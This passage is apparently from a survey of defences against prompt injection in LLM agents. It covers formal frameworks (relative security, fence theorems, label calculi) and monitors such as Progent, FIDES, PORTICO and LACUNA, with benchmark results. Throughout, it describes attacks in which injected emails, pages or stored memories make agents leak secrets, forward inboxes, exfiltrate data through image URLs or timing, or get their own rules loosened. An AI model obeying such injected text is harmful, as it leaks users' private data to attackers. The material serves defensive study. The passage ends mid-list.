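SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, describes noninterference as a successful foundation for military security policies, which forbid information to flow from a higher classification to a lower one. A personal assistant, however, may need to share private information to do its job. If Alice asks her assistant to tell anyone who requests a meeting when she is free, it violates noninterference by complying. An assistant that answered every request with "I cannot say" would satisfy noninterference but fail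 to do what she asked.

One remedy is declassification, in which a policy lists the secrets the agent may release. Goguen and Meseguer's framework can express this kind of controlled release. But Dongol objects that someone has to write such a policy for each task, and that the policy describes what the agent may release rather than what an injection adds.

Not every obeyed injection should count as a breach. If a stranger writes "send your availability" instead of asking for a meeting and the assistant obeys, the stranger learns only what a meeting request would have revealed.

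### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, covers agents that follow a fixed plan, and it uses the task itself as the release policy. A trusted planner turns Alice's request into a list of steps before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted interpreter carries them out. The model does work such as summarising, but it may also follow an instruction in something it has read and request a tool call outside the plan.

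The framework then compares this agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Roughly, an agent is relatively secure if an injection lets the attacker distinguish only secrets that the attacker could also distinguish by sending some input to the reference agent.

To state this exactly, let Sec(*r*) be the secrets in a run *r*, Act(*r*) the content that the attacker supplies and Obs(*r*) what the attacker sees. Two runs *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> leak the difference between secrets *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> if

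Sec(*r*<sub>1</sub>) = *s*<sub>1</sub>, Sec(*r*<sub>2</sub>) = *s*<sub>2</sub>, Act(*r*<sub>1</sub>) = Act(*r*<sub>2</sub>) and Obs(*r*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ Obs(*r*<sub>2</sub>).

The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair of runs, there are two runs of the reference agent that have the same starting memory and trusted inputs as the real runs and leak the same difference. The attacker must send the same content in both reference runs, but that content can differ from what the real agent received.

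This last detail makes the meeting assistant acceptable. If a stranger emails "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, it does something the reference agent would also do in reply to a genuine meeting request. But if the assistant also has a password-reset code in its memory, the stranger could ask for that too. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so an assistant that sends it is not relatively secure.

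Dongol assumes that the attacker decides which texts the model treats as instructions, which call each instruction produces and at which steps the model obeys, rather than trying to describe how real language models behave. The call's arguments may depend on everything in the agent's memory, including the secrets. A proof that covers every such choice also covers a model that obeys every malicious instruction, provided that the model's timing does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.

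Relative security does not measure how much leaks. Suppose Alice's plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit code and replies only "right" or "wrong". An injection then makes the agent send the stranger the code. The stranger would have needed up to 9,999 guesses to be sure of the code and now has it after one email. The agent is still relatively secure, because for any two codes, some guess makes the reference agent answer differently. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter, uniform version, in which the reference agent's input may depend on what the attacker sent but not on the secrets. One fixed guess cannot distinguish all pairs of codes, so this agent does not meet the stricter definition.

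Removing a permission can make a relatively secure agent insecure. If the plan intentionally uses Send to give the attacker a secret, an injection that sends the same secret through Fetch leaks nothing new. But if the monitor revokes Send, the reference agent no longer discloses the secret and the injection still does. A designer who changes the permissions therefore has to check the whole system again.

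### Where the fence goes

A fence is a rule by which the monitor revokes tools when the agent reads untrusted content, as it does with Fetch in the summary example. Dongol's fence theorem generalizes this example. Suppose the monitor revokes a set of tools at the first untrusted read, no trusted input restores them, and each injected instruction produces a single call to one of these tools. Then the agent is relatively secure for every fixed plan, regardless of which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them.

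The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, there are no injected instructions, so both agents act identically. After that read, the monitor refuses every injected call, and a refused call has no effect that the attacker can see. The reference agent waits during these refused calls. When the real agent returns to its plan, both agents take the same step and get the same answer from the monitor. Each run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, attacker input and visible messages. This match is stronger than relative security requires and also satisfies the uniform version.

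The theorem holds for an attacker who sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Dongol extends it to attackers who can time the agent's steps, on the extra condition that the secrets do not affect which step of the plan comes next. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also assumes that the model eventually stops following injected instructions.

The timing of the revocation is crucial. Dongol shows this with a variant in which the plan itself revokes Send, through a step called Lock:

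| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected Send can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read email, read secret, Lock | The secret, if the model obeys just before Lock |
| Middle | Read email, Lock, read secret | Anything private already in the agent's memory |
| Early | Lock, then read email | Nothing, because the monitor refuses the call |

The middle fence removes Send before the agent reads the secret. But the agent may already hold private data from an earlier task, and the model can send this data between reading the email and reaching Lock. Only the early fence works against every single-call injection. A monitor that revokes the tools as part of the read itself, as in the fence theorem, also leaves no gap.

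An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its revoked tools back. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent running in a loop reads a confidential report each day, which restores Send, and then a stranger's email, which revokes it. On the second day, the new report restores Send while the first day's email is still in the model's context, and the model obeys that email and sends out the new report. Restoring Send only when a new session begins with an empty context prevents this leak.

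### Approving a tool and approving a call

A fence on Send rules out any task in which the agent replies to an email after reading it. User approval can allow such replies. Suppose the assistant reads an email and Alice approves a reply. If her approval permits the next use of Send, whatever the message, an injection in the email can use it up. The model follows the injected instructions after Alice approves but before the plan sends her reply. The monitor allows the injected message, which contains private data, and then blocks Alice's reply because the approval has already been used.

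If Alice approves the exact message instead, the monitor refuses any other message. Dongol proves that the attacker receives only the approved replies, as long as the model does not keep obeying injections forever. This comes close to Lampson's masking rule, since Alice determines what goes into the channel. The proof assumes her approval is trustworthy, so it doesn't help if she approves a reply without noticing hidden characters in it.

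Timing still leaks some information. If the injection asks the agent to send a private code, and the code happens to equal the reply that Alice approved, the monitor allows the call and the reply goes out one step earlier than planned. An attacker who can detect the earlier sending learns that the code equals the reply. Such a match is very unlikely for a long random code, but an attacker who can influence what Alice approves could use this method to test guesses at the code.

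A limit on the number of messages has the same weakness as approving a tool. If the monitor allows one Send per run, an injection can use it to send the reset code before the plan sends the calendar. If the plan sends the calendar before reading the email, the injection has no Send left to use.

### What the fence theorem costs and assumes

If the monitor revokes a tool after an untrusted read and the plan still needs it, the task fails. Dongol models an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which a stranger's bug report made the agent publish private data in a proposed change to a public project. Revoking the tool for proposing changes stops this attack. But the user had asked the agent to deal with bug reports, which may well require proposing a change, and the monitor would block that too. Relative security does not count this failure, because the reference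 agent runs under the same monitor and fails in the same way, so even a monitor that denies everything satisfies it.

Dongol lists seven assumptions about the software around the model:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter carries out the plan | The model skips or alters a step |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The agent runs its own browser |
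| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The text arrives before the monitor revokes the tools |
| Silent denials | A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message reveals the request |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Showing a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
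| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model keeps from untrusted text | A stored memory brings back an old instruction |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources that the plan trusts | A calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

Several of these can fail in ordinary products. Dongol models an attack in which a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display images whose addresses contained the user's messages. A fence that treats the memory as trusted fails here, because each new session loads the instruction while the image tool is still available. The fence theorem applies again if the monitor counts loading the memory as an untrusted read.

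The theorem is also limited to injections that produce one call at a time. An injection that can run a whole program may be able to leak a secret without making any calls. For example, if the plan reads an email and sends it back to its author, an injected program can overwrite the stored email with a secret, which the plan's own Send then delivers. Dongol proves that a fence suffices against such programs if they run in a sandbox that discards everything they write and the fence covers reads as well as calls. Reads matter because a program can leak a secret bit by fetching one page from the attacker's server if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1.

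The framework excludes attacks that disclose nothing, which Dongol calls hijacking. It also excludes side channels, groups of agents, errors by the planner and tools whose reply depends on the call. A search engine run by the attacker is such a tool, because the attacker can choose the results after seeing the query. Most importantly, the framework does not cover the many agents whose model chooses every call, reading each result before deciding on the next. These agents have no plan made before the untrusted content arrived, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

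### The 25 verdicts

Dongol applies the definition to 25 small agents, finding 10 secure and 9 leaky. For the other 6, the verdict depends on further conditions, such as whether the attacker sees refusals. These numbers don't measure how often real agents leak, because the agents are test cases for the definition, not a sample of real products. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only one or two specific attacks. For instance, an agent that may fetch only a newsletter's page is secure against the two injections that Dongol models. But an injected instruction to fetch the newsletter when the secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise leaks the secret to an attacker who can time the agent's steps, because the request goes out only when the secret is 0.

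Marking untrusted passages and asking the model to ignore instructions in them fails in this framework, however the developer marks them. The attacker may choose the model, and for any model that obeys the unmarked text, there is another that obeys the marked version. Marking may still help with real models, but its success depends on how the model behaves.

The dual-LLM pattern does better, but it still leaks if the quarantined model drafts replies with access to Alice's private notes. Labelling everything derived from the notes as private and refusing to send it prevents this leak however the quarantined model behaves, but it also blocks honest replies.

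Labels that follow only the data can also miss leaks through the plan's choices. Suppose the plan asks the quarantined model a question and sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. The monitor allows either number because both are public constants. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and the stranger then learns one bit about the notes from which number arrives.

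Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all the theorems and verdicts. The formal development is about 31,600 lines in 89 files. Dongol used AI models to help write the theorems and proofs, and the human check was a comparison of each definition and theorem in the paper with its formal counterpart. The machine check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but it cannot establish that an agent in use satisfies the seven assumptions.

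### Labels in a programming language for agents

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built entirely from functions, with operations for prompting a model, starting a temporary side conversation and clearing the conversation. Data can carry the labels U for untrusted and S for secret. A result inherits the labels of everything that influenced it, including the conditions that decided which part of the program ran. This prevents the leak through the choice between 1 and 0.

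Their example is an assistant that must find the sender's address in the user's latest email and send a meeting reminder there. In an ordinary agent, one conversation contains both the email and the tool calls. When they added a fake system message to the email, this agent sent a cancellation instead. In their second version, a model writes the program for the task before the agent reads the email. The program gets the address from a quarantined model, but it already contains the reminder's subject and text. The function that sends emails checks that neither the subject nor the text carries the label U. With the same injected email, this version sent the correct reminder.

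Their theorem covers two programs that differ only in parts whose labels an observer may not see. If both programs finish, the observer cannot tell their results apart. For the reminder, this means that no change to the email can alter the subject or text of a message the program sends. The address, however, comes from the email and so carries the label U, and the check does not cover it. An injection could therefore still cause the reminder to go to the wrong person.

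The theorem does not hold for every program in the language, because programs can test labels and the result of a test can reveal a secret. Suppose the levels of secrecy are low, medium and high. Two values are both labelled "medium", but one contains a part labelled "high". Someone with low clearance should not be able to tell them apart. However, a program can test whether each value may flow to the medium level, and only the value with the "high" part fails the test. The language treats these results as public because programs could not otherwise base policy decisions on them.

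Garby and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for three restricted kinds of program:

- programs that never test labels
- programs that use only one label besides the default of trusted and public
- programs that test labels only through assertions, which never finish if the test fails, or through a stricter test whose answer carries a label of its own

The reminder program belongs to the last group because it uses an assertion. The theorem applies only when both programs finish, so an observer may still learn something by noticing that an expected message never arrives. The theorem also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same conversation, and that all data is in the program from the start. Tools that fetch new data from outside are left for future work.

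The two results protect against different attacks. Dongol's framework does not cover a fake cancellation, because it discloses nothing. Garby and colleagues can rule one out by requiring a trusted subject and text, but their approach has no equivalent of the reference agent, so it cannot allow a disclosure just because the task calls for it. They mention a policy under which messages with secret content may go only to recipients on a list. Alice's assistant could then tell a colleague on the list when she is free, but not a stranger who asks for a meeting.

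This language, unlike Dongol's, can express an agent whose model chooses every call, but the labels make the agent almost useless for such a task. Once the email enters the conversation, every later response from the model carries the label U, including the text of any message it writes. The check on outgoing emails then refuses every message, even if the email contained no attack.

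## Experiments that limit what the agent may do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns that keep untrusted input from triggering consequential actions. Each pattern restricts what the agent may do, so the agent can no longer perform some tasks.

| Pattern | How it works | Example of a task it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result | "Find the cheapest flight and book it", because the booking depends on the search |
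| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | "Do what my colleague's email asks", because the email determines the calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns an answer in a restricted form | "Find where these two contracts contradict each other", because no model reads both |
| Dual LLM | The model with the tools handles untrusted text only by its label | "Keep searching until you understand the problem", because that model has to read what it finds |
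| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program for the task before it reads anything untrusted | "Fix whatever this error report describes", because nobody can write the steps in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has turned it into, say, a database query | "Answer in the style of my question", because the model that answers no longer has the question |

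Researchers have built systems that try to make some of these tasks possible again. The agent may read any text, and software checks what it then tries to do. Four such systems check the agent's actions using rules for the current task, labels on data, permissions that expire, and a programming language's type system.

Three of the four were tested on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat service Slack. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. It measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal (the attack success rate) and how often it completes the user's task (its utility).

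### Rules for a single task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor whose rules cover the name of the tool being called and the arguments of the call. A language model writes the rules for each task.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to carry out the to-do list in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The tasks are to summarise her recent emails and send her the summary on Slack. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward her inbox to eve@evil.com.

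1. Before the agent reads any email, the policy model writes the first rules from Alice's request and the list of tools. They allow only a search for that one email, and Progent blocks every call that no rule allows.
2. The agent finds the to-do list. The policy model proposes new rules for reading emails, looking up Slack accounts and sending Slack messages. Because these rules allow more than before, they need approval.
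3. The agent looks up Alice's Slack name, which is "alice". The policy model narrows one rule to `allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"`. This takes effect without approval.
4. The agent reads the 20 latest emails, including the malicious one. If that email tricks the policy model into proposing a rule for sending email, the proposal needs approval too.
5. If nobody approves it, Progent refuses the call that would forward the inbox and returns an error message. The agent carries on and posts the summary.

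Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. Between approvals, the agent's permissions therefore cannot grow, even if an injection completely misleads the policy model.

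The approvals are the weak point, because the proposals in steps 2 and 4 both come from the text of an email, and whoever approves them has to tell the legitimate one from the malicious one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may cause Progent to loosen its rules. The solver detects this, but someone still has to refuse the change.

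In the main experiments, Shi, He and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions gave no protection. Even so, with GPT-4o as both agent and policy model, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark for injections, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility changed little on either benchmark. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first set of rules, which the policy model writes before it has seen anything untrusted. Without later updates, these rules reduced the rate to 2.5%.

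When a person with good security awareness reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates there were expansions, so the reviewer would have few to approve. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks, but whoever wrote them had to know which tools to trust.

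Shi, He and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at Progent itself. One was an instruction to the policy model to allow all tools, another added a reminder to permit whatever the attack needed, and a third used AgentVigil, a program that automatically searches for effective injections. Even with every expansion approved, these attacks raised the attack success rate only slightly.

Progent does not cover attacks that use only permitted tool calls. Shi, He and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel data could simply falsify it. They also treat text that misleads the user as out of scope. They give no figures for running time or token use, although Progent needs a model call to write the first rules and up to two more after each tool call.

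### Labels on data

Progent can restrict who receives a message, but that does not prevent the agent from putting a secret in the message. If the task requires posting to a shared Slack channel, an injection could make the agent include Alice's bank details in the post.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) address this by attaching two labels to data. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. As in Garby and colleagues' language, a result inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

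Their system, FIDES, checks these labels before each tool call. Its basic policy for consequential calls allows a call only if all the data that influenced it is trusted. Its policy for messages allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the content.

The first policy would block most of an ordinary agent's useful work after a single untrusted email. FIDES therefore hides tool results in variables, as the dual-LLM pattern does, but only when showing a result to the main model would change the conversation's label. For example, a user might ask, "Read my three latest emails, and if one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar".

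1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores their untrusted parts in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names.
2. The main model asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no.
3. The main model reads the answer. It is untrusted, but a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy can make an exception for it.
4. If the answer is yes, the main model asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which the main model does not open.
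5. The main model calls the calendar tool with that variable. The untrusted emails have affected only one bit of the decision to make this call.

This allows a task that a fixed plan cannot express, because the emails determine whether the agent makes the calendar call. But a stranger can still put a false meeting in Alice's calendar. The policy could also require the call's arguments to be trusted, but that would block genuine meetings as well as false ones.

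The secrecy guarantee is weaker than noninterference. FIDES can stop secret data from flowing directly into a message, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls may learn something about that data. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would essentially forbid every publicly visible call after the agent has read something secret.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools. Against an ordinary agent without checks, they counted 152 successful attacks. With checks, they counted none, either for FIDES or for the ordinary agent. The difference between the two was in how many tasks they could still complete when there was no attack:

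| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average utility across the four environments fell from 84% to 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and to 50% for FIDES. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variables or making unnecessary calls. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks also grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

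A better model cannot recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment because untrusted text would decide it, which the policy is meant to prevent. The agent cannot determine from the label whether Alice's bill is genuine or forged.

The count of zero successful attacks also depends on two choices by Costa and colleagues. They marked as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack uses, which assumes that whoever assigns the labels knows where hostile text can appear. They also corrected by hand AgentDojo's scoring, which had counted three successes against FIDES with checks. Across all the agents, some of the cases they removed were calls that the checks had blocked. Others were Slack messages that the policy allowed or attacks that only changed the text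 of an answer, so zero means that no attack violated the policy.

Costa and colleagues did not report any attack designed to defeat FIDES, and their tests left out the restricted answers of step 2 because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. They also did not measure how much time and how many tokens the calls to the quarantined model add.

### Permissions that expire

An agent may need a permission for one part of a task but not for the rest. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studies this problem in coding agents, which edit files, run tests and use the network. His monitor, PORTICO, withdraws a temporary permission when the work that required it is finished. Dongol's fence instead withdraws tools when the agent reads untrusted text.

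In the main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout to the file `src/api.py` and carry the change over to `src/serialization.py`. Before the task starts, a written contract lists what the agent may use immediately, what it may request later and what is forbidden.

1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids this file.
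3. It requests access to the serialization file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues two handles, one for reading the file and one for writing to it. Like Hardy's capabilities, a handle identifies a resource and authorises its use.
4. The agent edits the file through the handles and runs the tests.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels both handles. The agent may still have the file's name in its context, but it can no longer read or change the file.

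PORTICO launches the tests itself and ignores any claim from the agent that it has finished. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the agent keep a permission open by claiming that it was still working.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that grants the same permissions at the same moments but never withdraws them. In ten runs, the agent tried to read the file again after the subtask had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them. In six further cases, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B received a malicious instruction to reuse an expired permission to write to a file, tamper with version control or contact an outside server. PORTICO again refused every attempt, and the other version carried out all six.

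These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they follow almost directly from its design. Santos-Grueiro notes that the six cases do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. PORTICO also recorded no violations in his larger test suites, which is unsurprising because the contract it enforced also defined what counted as a violation. In the suite designed to tempt agents into unsafe actions, an unrestricted agent violated the contract in every run, and an agent limited to a fixed list of permitted tools violated it in 82% of runs.

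In 185 runs of coding tasks that needed temporary access, agents under PORTICO succeeded 161 times, compared with 180 for agents with a fixed list of permitted tools. When PORTICO granted nothing beyond the initial permissions, the success rate dropped to 21%, so most successes depended on agents requesting more access. Santos-Grueiro also tested 42 combinations of contract and model on real software projects. Agents completed 31 of these tasks with expiring permissions and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts withdrew access too early, and some agents did not ask for it again.

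In Santos-Grueiro's main test on real projects, including the web framework Flask, every system completed all 14 tasks without a violation, even the unrestricted agent. PORTICO can therefore work with ordinary code, but this test gives no evidence that it makes such work safer. Somebody also has to write the contracts, and he did not measure how long that takes.

### Checking a program before it runs

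Some agents write short programs that combine several tool calls. A monitor can check each call as the program runs, but if it refuses the fifth call, the first four have already taken effect. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any of it runs.

Their agents write in Scala, a programming language in which every value has a type, such as a whole number or a piece of text. When the surrounding software requests code from the model, it specifies the type of result it needs. The compiler, which translates the code for the machine, checks that the new code fits. If it doesn't, the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again. For example, a model might write code that subtracts 50 from an account balance and then returns a sentence where the software needs a number. The compiler rejects all of the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays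 the same.

Types can also limit what the code may do. With capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, code can open a file or a network connection only if it holds a capability for it, and the code's type records which capabilities it can use. LACUNA is thus a guard in Amer and colleagues' sense. It checks whether a program could use the network at all, which avoids the undecidable question of what the program will do. Like the checkers Hamlen and colleagues describe, it therefore rejects some harmless programs.

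Suppose Alice wants a summary of a confidential contract, and her agent uses an online model that must not see the text.

1. Her software puts the text into a container called `Classified`. Code can work on the contents only through a pure function, one that holds no capabilities and so cannot reach files, the network or the screen.
2. The online model writes a program without seeing the text. The program contains a pure function that asks a trusted model on Alice's own computer to process the contract.
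3. The compiler checks the program. If the function tries to send the text to a website, the compiler rejects the whole program.
4. The program runs, and the local model reads the contract and writes code to produce the summary. The compiler checks this code in the same way.
5. The summary comes back inside another `Classified` container, so the online model cannot read it either.

An instruction hidden in the contract may mislead the local model, but the code it writes cannot send the text out. The agent accepts unrestricted input and must produce output in a checked language, much as von Hippel and Miyazono recommend for database queries.

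Zhao and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to LACUNA and gave each agent only the capabilities its task required. They compared the results with published figures for CaMeL, a 2025 system. According to Shi, He and colleagues, CaMeL works out the program's steps from the user's trusted request, so that untrusted data cannot change them. The percentages in the table are shares of user tasks completed.

| Model | System | Successful attacks | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel |
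|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 7 of 949 | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 0 of 949 | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini | LACUNA | 1 of 949 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 1 of 949 | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |

Few of the 949 attacks succeeded, but the comparison includes no undefended agent, so it is unclear how many the type checks stopped and how many the models would have ignored anyway. Zhao and colleagues explain that an attack can still succeed by misusing a capability the task needs. The compiler enforces the limits a developer sets, but it cannot determine how narrow they should be.

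Requiring the agent to write type-correct programs also makes it somewhat less useful. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's programs for the retail tasks, and the model needed about seven extra attempts per task. On the telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the programs written by the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each new attempt requires another model call and another compiler run.

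### Tools with unlimited uses

The main objection to all these limits is that an agent's most useful tools are too general for them. A rule can check the recipient field of an email tool, but a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, can delete files, install software, contact a server or start any other program. A browser can open a news article or transfer all the money out of a bank account. A list of permitted tools that includes the shell permits almost everything, but a coding agent can do little without it.

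Rules about arguments help less for shell calls than for email, because the argument of a shell call is itself a program. A rule might allow `python report.py`, but what that command does depends on a file the agent may have written a minute earlier. The undecidability results rule out a general method for predicting what such a file will do.

PORTICO tries to translate each shell command into the files, network addresses and other resources it affects. If PORTICO cannot classify a command, it refuses the command or asks for approval. Santos-Grueiro tested this translation on the commands that came up in his experiments and does not claim that it covers everything a shell can express.

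Even Santos-Grueiro's simple example has a gap that no rule about commands can close. The agent may edit `src/api.py` and run the tests, which execute whatever the file contains. An injected instruction could make the agent write code that reads the forbidden notes, then run it through the permitted test command. PORTICO would allow both calls. Only a sandbox around the test process could stop the read, and in his guarantees he leaves such isolation to other software.

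Agents that use browsers and other graphical programs are even harder to restrict. A click is only a position on the screen, so the same click can open a message on one page and confirm a payment on another. Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot handle these agents. They suggest that future policies could confine clicks to one region of the screen, but a hostile website could put a dangerous button there.

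A sandbox can limit a general-purpose tool, such as a shell or a browser, by checking the specific lower-level actions it performs. However an agent writes a command to delete a file, the command must eventually make a system call to delete it, and the sandbox can refuse that call. Similarly, a browser sandbox can check the requests sent to websites instead of checking clicks. It could allow the requests that load a shop's pages and refuse the one that places an order.

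Lower-level actions reveal less about their purpose, however. The operating system can detect that a program has connected to a code-sharing site, but not whether it is downloading a library or uploading a secret. A browser sandbox can examine the request itself, but somebody has to work out which requests on each website place orders, change passwords or publish messages. If a website uses the same kind of request for harmless and harmful actions, a rule for those requests also has to check their contents.

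LACUNA instead replaces the shell with Scala, a language whose effects the compiler can track. But Scala programs can normally bypass the compiler's checks by starting outside programs or by using reflection, which looks up code by name while the program runs. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend a compiler setting that forbids both. The agent then has no ordinary shell and can use outside programs only through tools a developer has provided. This works well if the developer can foresee which tools the task will need, but people often give agents a shell because they cannot predict that.

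### What the attack figures measure

The attack success rates of Progent, FIDES and LACUNA can't be used to rank the three systems, even though all the rates were measured on AgentDojo. Shi, He and colleagues removed two attacks and rescored a third by hand, Costa and colleagues decided case by case which successes counted, and Zhao and colleagues adapted the whole benchmark to another programming language. The underlying models also differ greatly in how well they resist injections. In the Progent experiments, the same set of attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o but only 6.8% against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4. Progent reduced the second figure to 0.5%. A rate near zero is therefore much weaker evidence that a defense works if the model would have resisted most of the attacks without it.

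Fixed attack texts mainly test whether an injection fools the model, but a monitor with fixed rules blocks forbidden calls even when the model is fooled. An attacker who knows the defence would instead try to change the rules or reach the goal through permitted calls.

Of the four, only Progent has a language model rewrite its rules during the task. Shi, He and colleagues tested three attacks on that process. The results are reassuring, but they cannot show that a more determined attacker would fail when every expansion of the agent's permissions is approved automatically.

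To measure how much harm an attacker can do through permitted calls, researchers could replace the model with a program that the attacker controls completely. Dongol's proofs assume this much control over the model, and some of Santos-Grueiro's tests use scripted agents in a similar way, though only to try expired permissions. None of the AgentDojo experiments replaced the model this way. Shi, He and colleagues set Progent to allow all read-only tools that they considered harmless, whatever the task. If the allowed tools include one for reading web pages, an attacker in full control of the agent could send out private data by putting it in the web addresses the agent requests, and the monitor would allow every call.

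## Experiments that limit what the agent may read, and direct comparisons

Input limits act on text before it reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions, whereas the experiments described so far tested checks on what the agent tried to do. Researchers have tested input limits ranging from filters that remove whatever looks like an attack to channels that carry only numbers and fixed choices.

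### Filters that look for hostile text

A filter reads each email or web page before the agent does and blocks it if it looks like an injection. Many filters are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve recent defences, four of them stand-alone filters. They defeated all twelve, and their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them.

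Filters can also reduce the number of legitimate tasks an agent completes. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested one on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 8.0%, but also the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.0% to 41.5%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own proposal, the Sanitizer, is a language model that knows the user's task and rewrites each tool result to leave out anything that looks like an injected instruction. No AgentDojo attack got past it, and the agent still completed 74.1% of its tasks. They then tried harder to break it on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the standard attacks all failed again. Injections disguised as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. When a language model that knew about the Sanitizer refined the attacks that had failed over ten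 rounds, the total rose to 30.0%. The 0% success rate in the first test therefore depended heavily on the attacks being weak.

Picking out the data an agent needs may be easier than recognising what it should not see. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give the example of an agent that needs someone's email address and receives the whole contact record, including a comments field where an injection could hide. Before each tool call, their system prompts the model to specify the expected data, its format and its range. After the call, a model extracts only that data from the result.

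This doesn't help if the agent needs a long text, such as an email it has to summarise. For these cases, Yu and colleagues show the text to a model and, if it responds with a tool call, have it remove the passages responsible. With both steps, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but the tests used only three fixed styles of attack. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated, relies on a similar check. The extraction step also depends on a language model to apply the format, and an injection might mislead that model too.

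### Numbers and fixed choices instead of text

A stricter limit lets no free text through. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extend the dual-LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text and a privileged model holds the tools. The quarantined model may send the privileged one only four types of data:

- integers
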